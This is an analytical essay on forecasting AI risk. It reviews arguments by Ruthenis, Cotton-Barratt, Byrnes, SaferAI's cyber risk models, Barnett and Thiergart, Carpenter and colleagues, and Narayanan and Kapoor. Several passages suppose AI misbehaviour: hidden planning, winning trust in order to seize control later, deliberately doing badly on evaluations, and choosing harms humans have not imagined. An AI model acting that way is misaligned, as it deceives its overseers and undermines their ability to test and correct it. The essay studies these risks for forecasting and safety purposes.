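A forecast of risk also needs evidence about how dangerous a capable system would be, and researchers can only experiment on the systems they have. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that these experiments reveal very little about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The classic fears are about systems that can model the world and plan as people do, but with more processing power and different values. Researchers are experimenting on language models, which he thinks belong to a different class. He points out that nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in a video game from 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people call both AI.

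Ruthenis accepts much of the evidence that language models are safe. He even thinks developers could make them a thousand times larger without any risk that they would destroy humanity on their own initiative. But he believes that they are safe because they can't plan in secret towards distant goals, and that this inability also prevents them from inventing new fields of science. He calls the limit on capability and the limit on risk "the same limit", so he expects developers who remove one to remove the other.

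He describes how this might happen. A researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe and carries on improving them. The researcher then finds a small change to the architecture that overcomes some limitation, and doesn't notice that the proof of safety depended on that limitation. Everyone still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor adjustment. A forecaster would have years of data on harmless models and no warning about the next one.

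Ruthenis's view of what language models can do now looks at least partly wrong. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the company's shorter research tasks on their own. He could reply that nobody has shown these agents founding a new field, or that the extra training has already moved them out of the class he called safe. The second reply would make his argument very hard to test, because if a system counts as AGI only when it is dangerous, no harmless system can be evidence against him.

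Several people objected in the comments. One thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, since researchers can build models with planted flaws and study those. The same commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while doing all its serious planning in text that people can read. Another thought the probability was much higher. An AI that did this could pass Ruthenis's limit on capability without passing his limit on risk. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate but mostly stood by the argument.

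The commenter's more basic objection was that Ruthenis has even less evidence for his own position, since language models exist and the systems he fears may never exist. He reasons from the fact that humans can deceive and plot, but someone else could reason from the fact that humans tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. The commenter argued that an analogy is useful only when the same cause operates in both cases. An electronic circuit can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Nobody has shown that whatever makes humans scheme would also be present in a future AI.

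Ruthenis answered that humans are the only generally intelligent systems anyone can observe, and that developers should have to show that a new system is safe before they test it. The second point could be a good rule about the burden of proof, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between a probability of 5% and one of 50%.

The commenter who made this objection still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%. He expected the danger to come from software that people build around a model to make it pursue goals, whereas Ruthenis expected it to come from hidden planning inside the model. The two could accept the same capability forecast and still recommend different precautions.

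### Opening the black box

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint about the whole field in 2023, saying that too much work on AI risk treated transformative AI as a black box and tried to plan around it. He set out to show what people could learn by looking inside language models.

He thought it was a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability, because language models had improved by imitating human writing more and more closely. Near human level, developers would have to find other ways to improve their models, and he expected those to be somewhat slower. Developers have found other ways, including reinforcement learning, but METR's time horizons began to double faster in 2024. Knowing the mechanism helped him foresee that the source of progress would change, but not how fast progress would then be.

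His other lessons are about danger. A language model that only continues a text isn't pursuing a goal, so he asks how a system built from one might come to have goals. Developers can fine-tune the model, training it further and keeping whatever changes make it succeed, but then they have little idea what it is trying to achieve. They can instead use scaffolding, ordinary software that gives the model a written goal, asks for a plan and feeds each step back to it. People can then read the goal and the plan, and change the goal by editing a sentence.

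Cotton-Barratt much prefers scaffolding on safety grounds, and he suggests that developers agree not to fine-tune models into effective agents. He admits that scaffolding may stop being readable as computing power grows if developers optimise it as well.

He lists eight kinds of risk and is unwilling to put the chance of existential catastrophe from any of the first seven below 1%. The table below includes five of those seven. The risks and remedies are his, but the middle column is inferred from his descriptions.

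| Risk | How much it depends on design | One of his remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents with unreadable goals gain influence | Heavily, since scaffolding would leave the goals readable | Conventions against making agents by fine-tuning |
| A new kind of AI replaces language models and is harder to understand | Heavily | Restrict research into such systems |
| AI speeds up research on capabilities before research on safety | Partly, since some designs may suit one kind of research better | Automate the safety research first |
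| AI research makes a very destructive technology widely available | Slightly | Arms-control treaties that AI helps to enforce |
| One group uses automated research to seize power | Slightly | Prevent any one group from gaining too much power |

A forecaster who uses only general parameters can say something about the last two rows, because they depend mainly on how much research AI can do and who controls it. For the first two, the forecaster would have to know or guess what the systems are like inside.

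### Risks that any architecture might share

In a series of essays on AGI safety, Cameron Berg tries to separate the risks that any learning system could pose from those that depend on how it learns. His main candidate for the first group is misalignment, in which a system's goals or methods differ from what people intended. Suppose someone asks an AI to raise living standards in poor countries. It might do this in the wrong way, by making a few people so rich that average income rises. Or it might adopt excellent economic policies for the wrong reason, to win people's trust and later take control. Both failures could happen whether or not the system is a neural network.

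Berg's clearest case is a person who gives an obedient AI a terrible goal, such as designing a biological weapon. The AI's design hardly affects whether someone will make such a request, although he notes that some designs could make the request more dangerous than others.

He also explains that such general claims are of limited use because they can apply to every architecture only by being vague. To prevent misalignment, engineers have to know what it would look like in a particular system, and a remedy that works for one system may fail for another. The vagueness is also a problem for forecasters, because "any AI might be misaligned" means only that misalignment is possible, and they need to estimate how often it would happen.

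Berg thinks the level of risk depends partly on whether a system keeps learning after its release. If it does, developers have to consider every way it might develop, instead of making one finished version safe. Two systems could have the same time horizon at release and differ greatly in how much anyone knows about their behaviour a year later.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", which would be quite different from language models. He thinks a small team could take such a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or even days, using very little computing power. If he is right, a forecaster who tracked the largest training runs would be watching the wrong projects. Capability tests might not help much either, because the system would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous.

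Byrnes complains that most safety researchers agree the paradigm might change, but answer every other question about the future as if it won't. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but offers a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are weak evidence that thousands of well-funded AI researchers have overlooked a much better kind of AI.

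### Timing and danger need different evidence

Byrnes discusses the speed of such a takeoff in one post and the danger of misalignment in another. The separation is useful because someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A new kind of AI might appear suddenly and be easy to control, or take decades to develop and still be dangerously misaligned.

The same distinction applies to forecasts that ignore architecture. Let w(d) be the probability that a system of design d is the first to cross a dangerous threshold by some date, and let H(d) be the probability of serious harm if it does. Then

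risk = Σ w(d) · H(d)

where the sum covers every possible design. Adding up the values of w alone gives the probability that some system crosses the threshold by that date, which is what a capability forecast estimates.

Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance that someone builds a system with a given level of capability, whatever its design, at 50%. Suppose the chance of harm from such a system is 2% if people can read its reasoning and 20% if they can't. With the same capability forecast, the overall risk is 1% if the first such system is certain to be readable, 10% if it is certain to be unreadable, and 5.5% if the two are equally likely.

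Researchers can get evidence about timing from the history of progress. They can check whether trends bent when methods changed, or give an old method far more computing power and see how much it improves, as in Yudkowsky's example from 2006. But even a perfect historical record would leave H unknown. To learn about it, researchers have to compare equally capable systems that work differently and check, for instance, whether people can catch one misbehaving more easily than the other.

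If, as Ruthenis argues, only one dangerous kind of system can cross the threshold, then H has a single value and forecasters don't need to know which design will come first. But they couldn't estimate that value from current models, because none of those would be of that kind.

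## The case for modelling each harm separately

A capability forecast leaves out H, the chance that a system causes serious harm once it has crossed a dangerous threshold. Some researchers think forecasters should estimate this chance separately for each kind of harm, using a risk model, which is an explicit chain of factors leading from a system's capabilities to the resulting damage. The most detailed examples come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

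Both papers object to how AI companies usually manage risk. A company picks a capability threshold, tests whether a new model exceeds it, and adds safeguards if it does. Nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. US aviation regulators, by contrast, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

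The report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Several of its authors, including Murray, helped develop the methods it discusses, so its long list of unsolved problems comes largely from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

### A small example

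Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt 5 attacks a year. Of these attacks, 4% succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage per year is

groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success = 20 × 5 × 0.04 × $2 million = $8 million

Now suppose AI lets each group make 8 attempts a year and raises the chance of success to 6%. The expected damage becomes

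20 × 8 × 0.06 × $2 million = $19.2 million

Neither change looks dramatic, but the factors multiply. Attempts rise 1.6 times and success 1.5 times, so damage rises 2.4 times.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Where the figure with AI comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 20 | Records of past attacks, plus a judgement that AI attracts no new groups |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 8 | Expert judgement |
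| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | Records of past attacks, plus a judgement that AI does not change the damage |

In SaferAI's method, experts estimate in advance what each factor would be at several levels of capability, and a benchmark score then determines which of their estimates to use. If a better model appears, the forecaster can look up a different estimate without asking the experts again. This makes the method suitable for forecasting, because someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores can use them to find next year's expected damage. But only the benchmark score measures the AI directly, and the rest of the calculation depends on judgement or past records.

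### How SaferAI builds a model

SaferAI starts by choosing scenarios, each described by its attacker, target and method of attack. The example lists in Murray and colleagues give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. For the cyber study, the team kept attacks that were realistic, had been common and seemed likely to become easier with AI, then dropped near-duplicates. This left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

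The team then splits each scenario into the same four factors as in the example. It usually divides the chance of success further into the steps an attacker must complete, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given the ones before it. The 4% in the example might come from a 50% chance of getting in, a 40% chance of spreading through the network, and a 20% chance of locking the victim's files before anyone intervenes. If AI raises only the last figure, from 20% to 30%, the total rises to 6%, but a defender who saw only the total would not know which step to protect.

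The next step is to estimate a baseline, the level of risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The team takes its figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet, so even these figures are uncertain. Murray and colleagues tested the review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot deliberate errors.

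The fourth step is to choose indicators of capability. The team considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. It kept Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests how well an AI can deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on deception.

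The experts connect the indicators to the factors. For each factor, the team asks what its value would be if a certain benchmark task were the hardest that the AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. This takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the model has ten factors and the team chose five tasks from each benchmark, so a full set of answers is 50 estimates. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

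Because of the workload, human experts estimated the effect of AI in only this scenario. For the other eight, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

Finally, the team combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, as in Epoch's Direct Approach. A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from the experts' ranges. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

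The simulation is necessary because multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong average. People tend to report the value they consider most likely, which is below the average if the range stretches further upwards than downwards. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks 8 attempts a year is most likely, and the fitted range runs from 5 to 23. The average is then 10. Using the average instead of the most likely value raises expected damage in the example from $19.2 million to $24 million.

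### What the cyber models found

The cyber study compares the baseline with the best AI of October 2025. At that point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI coding tool had the best result on BountyBench, 12.5%.

| Attack | Skill of attacker (1 = amateur, 5 = leading state) | Expected damage with AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise of all |
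| Data breach | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling login details | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service (overloading a website) | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small business | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large business | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. In general, it rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. The reasons differed between attacks. For example, AI made data breaches more frequent without making each attempt more likely to succeed. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change, partly because the simulated experts predicted that attackers who tried more often would be more likely to get caught. An attacker's skill had no consistent relationship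 with how much AI helped.

The two falls are probably weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also noticed that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same. The rise for phishing has a different weakness, since neither benchmark measures the ability to write a convincing message.

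Human experts and the language model both estimated only one scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the model's estimates for the other eight. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are each 55% lower, the total is lower by a factor of 11. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

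The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. Their average was higher than more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high values raised it substantially. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. The results support the claim that AI can raise risk in several ways, but they don't show by how much.

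### Bayesian networks and yes/no thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different use of risk models. It criticises AI companies for treating thresholds as strict cut-offs, so that a model counts as risky above a certain capability level and safe below it. Many thresholds also rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The AI company Magic, however, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. OpenAI suggested a doubling of an operator's productivity in an early version of its framework, but later removed that threshold.

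The proposed alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to combine its factors, but builds a separate one for each type of attack. The 2026 proposal focuses more on the wider system, including defences, and on the probability that harm will exceed a level society is willing to accept.

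A network with only three nodes shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model would give unskilled attackers real help. If it would, the chance of a major attack this year is 10%; if not, it is 1%. The overall chance is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

The developer now runs a test that 80% of helpful models pass, along with 20% of unhelpful ones. The new model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it would really help attackers rises to

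(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and the chance of a major attack rises to 6.7%. A yes/no threshold would have turned the same test result into a verdict of "dangerous", without any indication that the test is sometimes wrong. With the network, a regulator could set a limit of 5%, say, and require extra safeguards when the estimate passes it. The developer could then add a node for each safeguard and calculate whether the estimate falls below 5% again.

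SaferAI's published models can't yet answer that last question because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the earlier example, if only half the groups obtained the AI, expected damage would be $13.6 million instead of $19.2 million.

In a larger network, a node with ten yes/no causes has 1,024 possible combinations of causes, and each needs a probability unless the modeller assumes a simpler rule. A standard network also can't contain loops, although attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the field will need several kinds of model. A model designed to show whether risk has crossed a limit may be poor at showing which defence would reduce it most.

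### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Both approaches rely heavily on experts to link test scores to effects on real attackers. In the position paper *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose estimating part of this link from data.

They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

If 10% of novices can complete a task with ordinary tools such as web search, and 25% can when they also have AI, then U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 2.5. Testing the AI alone can show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answer.

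Such trials can take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest running trials on some models and fitting a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a coefficient that measures how much U changes when that score rises. Suppose there is only one benchmark, and a model scoring 20% gave an uplift of 1.5 and a model scoring 60% gave 2.5. The line through these points is U = 1 + 2.5 × score, so a new model that scores 80% should give an uplift of 3. Researchers would then need new trials only for occasional checks, or if the predicted uplift passed a level set in advance.

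This has the advantage of replacing some of the experts' guesses with measurements. But two trials are just enough to fit a line and leave no data to test it. With ten benchmarks and a constant term, researchers would need trials of at least eleven models to determine the coefficients, and more to check them. The prediction for a score of 80% also lies outside the range of the trials. It assumes that a higher score will mean the same thing for a new model as for the old ones, even if developers built the new one differently.

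Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use a safer task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on the safe task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest, for example, that results on the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on the others. A task that barely met this standard would leave almost 75% unexplained.

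Even a perfect prediction of this ratio might cover only part of a risk model. In the example with 20 groups, U for the chance of success is 1.5, which doesn't include the increase from 5 to 8 attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning trials to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, for example an uplift of 5. A trial that could only detect an uplift of 5 or more would probably miss the uplift of 1.5, even though expected damage more than doubled.

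### Correlations between the factors

Adding factors to a risk model makes each one easier to estimate but creates more relationships between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with 5 factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with 10 factors has 45. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has 10 factors, and therefore 45 such pairs. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, which is seldom realistic. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

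Suppose nobody knows how useful AI will be to the 20 groups. Attempts might be 5 or 11 a year, and the chance of success 3% or 9%, with even odds in each case. The averages are still 8 attempts and 6%. If the two factors are independent, expected damage is $19.2 million, with a 25% chance of the worst combination, which causes $39.6 million. If they are always high or low together, expected damage rises modestly to $22.8 million, but the chance of the worst combination doubles to 50%.

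SaferAI's method allows for some of this. Experts estimate each step of an attack on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on every parameter will produce some runs in which all the values are high. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though easier attacks should attract more people. Modelling every link would require many more numbers that nobody knows. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong reason to use fewer parameters, although a simpler model is less useful for deciding which step of an attack to defend.

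### Can experts connect scores to harm?

Few people know enough about both AI and a particular kind of attack to make these estimates, and those who do can still make mistakes. In the ransomware study, one expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Participants in the workshop of 22 experts also worried that benchmarks leave out much of what matters in a real attack, leaving experts to fill the gap with intuition. Using language models as experts saves time, but it makes a forecast of AI risk depend on an AI's judgement. If future models can detect that people are assessing them, their estimates might become less trustworthy as the risk grows.

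Supporters reply that experts already make these judgements whenever someone calls an AI model safe enough to release, and that writing down numbers makes the mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, people can go back and see which factor was wrong. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can complete all of BountyBench, criminal groups will on average carry out substantially more attacks in which they both steal a victim's files and lock them. Security companies could check this prediction, but attack methods and AI capabilities are changing at the same time, so a rise would not prove that AI had caused it. Trials and incident records can also test single links in the chain.

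This reply is convincing for common attacks, where evidence accumulates quickly. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because the purpose of the forecast is to prevent the events that would test it.

### Attacks that nobody listed

Adding up the risk from listed scenarios leaves out the risk from all the others, so Jackson and colleagues describe many current estimates as lower bounds. SaferAI prefers to model attacks that have happened before, so it is likely to miss a new kind of attacker, such as an AI agent acting on its own. Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model this year, but it does little to support a forecast for 2035. Some critics argue that nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

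A scenario on the list can also leave out rare disasters. Suppose that a successful attack usually causes $2 million of damage, but one in a thousand causes $2 billion. These rare disasters double the average damage per success, to about $4 million. With four successes a year, one would happen only about once in 250 years, too rarely to show up in recent records. SaferAI asks experts for the average damage and their uncertainty about it, and recommends that forecasters model extreme losses separately.

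Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Two models might disagree greatly about yearly damage but agree on which of three defences would prevent the most. That agreement would be enough to decide which defence to fund first, even if both totals were too low. But models that all omit the same attack would still agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

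A lower bound can also show that a risk is too high. If a government will accept at most $15 million of damage a year, and the listed attacks alone are expected to cause $19.2 million, the expected damage exceeds the limit however much the unlisted attacks add. An estimate of $8 million would not show that the risk was acceptable, because unlisted attacks might cause another $8 million.

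## The case against relying on the probabilities at all

Unlisted attacks are a problem for risk models, but some researchers think unknowns undermine every forecast of AI risk, whether it starts from a capability trend, a mechanism or a list of scenarios. These researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some want governments to halt its development and others oppose restricting it, but they all doubt that today's probabilities are a sound basis for either decision.

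### What a forecast from today's tests assumes

AI companies' safety plans usually contain a simple forecast. If a model lacks the easier "precursor" ability that the company expects to see before a dangerous one, the company assumes that a somewhat more powerful model would be safe too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify seven assumptions behind this forecast and judge whether anyone can justify them. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who worked on Epoch's Direct Approach.)

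| Assumption | Can anyone justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps in future for misuse by people, but not for AI acting on its own |
| The test tasks really measure the precursor | Perhaps for misuse, with expert help |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not at present |
| Evaluators bring out everything relevant that the model can do | Perhaps for misuse, if they have better access to the model than attackers |
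| The gap between precursor and danger is big enough to catch | No, since nobody can predict its size or whether it exists |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers must report it honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | A good track record would help, but none existed in 2024 |

The fifth assumption depends on how often the company runs its tests. Suppose it tests each time effective compute grows fourfold, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, so the tests are about seven months apart. If the precursor appears just after one test and the dangerous ability needs only three times as much effective compute as the precursor, the dangerous ability appears in less than six months, before the next test. If it needs ten times as much, the company gets nearly five months' warning at worst. More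 frequent tests would help, unless a new training method produces both abilities at once.

Even the capabilities of current models are hard to measure. In the companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart explain that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. After researchers built better supporting software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A forecast based on the first result would have started from too low an estimate of the model's ability.

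The sixth assumption is awkward for forecasters who ignore architecture, because Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators should track changes in architecture, data quality and training as well as total computation. A forecaster who extends a trend in time horizons tracks none of these.

A sudden jump in capability matters less for misuse, because a company can test the finished model and decide not to release it. A model that might act on its own could become dangerous earlier, during training or internal use, and it might deliberately do badly on the tests.

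Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop the development of high-risk systems unless the developer can show that the assumptions very probably hold. That may be a reasonable standard for a proof of safety, but a forecast can be useful with much weaker support. If precursor abilities appeared before dangerous ones in four cases out of five, failing to find a precursor would still make the dangerous ability less likely. Nobody knows the true rate, but researchers could check how often an easy ability preceded a related hard one in past models, and by how much. This would give a rough figure for ordinary abilities, though not necessarily for the most dangerous ones.

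### When nobody can list the outcomes

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people know what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, argues that advanced AI presents a deeper problem because people can't even list what might happen. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. It took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. AI has nothing comparable, so an analyst doesn't know which events to divide the probability among.

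A forecaster who can't list every outcome can still state a probability by adding "something else" to the list. For example, "AI causes a disaster that kills at least a million people" and "it doesn't" cover every possibility, including disasters nobody has thought of. But there is very little evidence for how likely "something else" is, and it could be most of the total. A forecast from general capability parameters has the same weakness, though it is harder to see, because H, the chance of harm from a capable system, has to include every unknown kind of harm.

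Carpenter and his co-authors want to shrink the unknown part. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known only to God. One group writes a detailed scenario, which moves an event from the third category to the second. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency publishes the results, and the process starts again with a new scenario.

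Their model is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, and the programme asked only about losses. Estimating how often an unprecedented attack will occur is probably harder, and the Atlanta exercise is no evidence that underwriters can do it.

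Keeping the underwriters separate from the people who write the story is meant to prevent a vivid story from frightening people into a high estimate. The underwriters can decide that it will almost never happen.

The paper also gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not doing any of this:

missed loss per year = (1 − π) · λ · ξ

Here λ is how many of the imagined events happen per year, ξ is their average cost, and π is the share of this risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. Suppose the underwriters expect one event every 50 years, at a cost of $100 billion. The expected loss is then $2 billion a year, and an analyst who would have noticed a quarter of it misses $1.5 billion a year.

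This treats the underwriters' estimates as correct. Carpenter and his co-authors admit that nobody can check the price of an imagined event, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. If the underwriters all rely on the same few past disasters, their errors may all go in the same direction. If the event really happens once in 500 years, the true expected loss is $0.2 billion. The underwriters' figure of $2 billion is then ten times too high, and the analyst who counted only a quarter of it, $0.5 billion, is closer.

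The third category never disappears, and nobody can measure how much of it remains. Carpenter and his co-authors warn that people may become overconfident after many rounds and underestimate it. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because a hostile AI system might deliberately choose actions that humans haven't imagined. The process may be more useful for finding defences than for calculating a total, because a detailed scenario shows where someone could have stopped the attack even if the probability assigned to it is wrong.

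### Narayanan and Kapoor on existential risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting human extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments using the results, particularly to justify laws that restrict what people can do. They think a government owes its citizens an explanation for such laws, and that a forecaster's probability estimate doesn't provide one.

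Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, by using a reliable model, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Scientists who study asteroids can use the first two together. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think there are no suitable past events and no reliable model, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

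People's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
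| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds. The differences between their probabilities matter greatly in a cost-benefit analysis. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best track record is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster estimates very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. They calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under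 another.

Those numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If every estimate were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%, so 300 questions are enough to raise serious doubts about the estimates. But nobody can assemble 300 questions about events like human extinction, and someone who estimates rare floods well may still be bad at estimating AI risk. The lack of comparable events therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case better than the hundred million forecasts do.

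Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimates, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictive laws.

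Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies mainly to the step from capability to catastrophe, and it leaves intact most of the work on when capabilities will arrive. They think people can usefully predict when AI will pass certain milestones, although they doubt that many benchmarks are informative about the real world. They agreed with the 96% chance that the forecasting site Metaculus gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by exam results.

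### Are people already using probabilities?

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus at the time, gives the best direct reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that anyone who recommends a policy already has a view about the risk, and that a number makes this view clearer than words such as "unlikely", which people interpret very differently.

People can also use numbers to say how they would react to new evidence. Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman seems to have missed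 this, but the mistake supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only promised to become "more concerned".

She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. This shows that a changing probability can be informative when the news is contradictory. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because the outcome was known within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works fairly well in geopolitics.

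Hickman is most effective when she questions their own recommendations. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that a particular law would make it worse.

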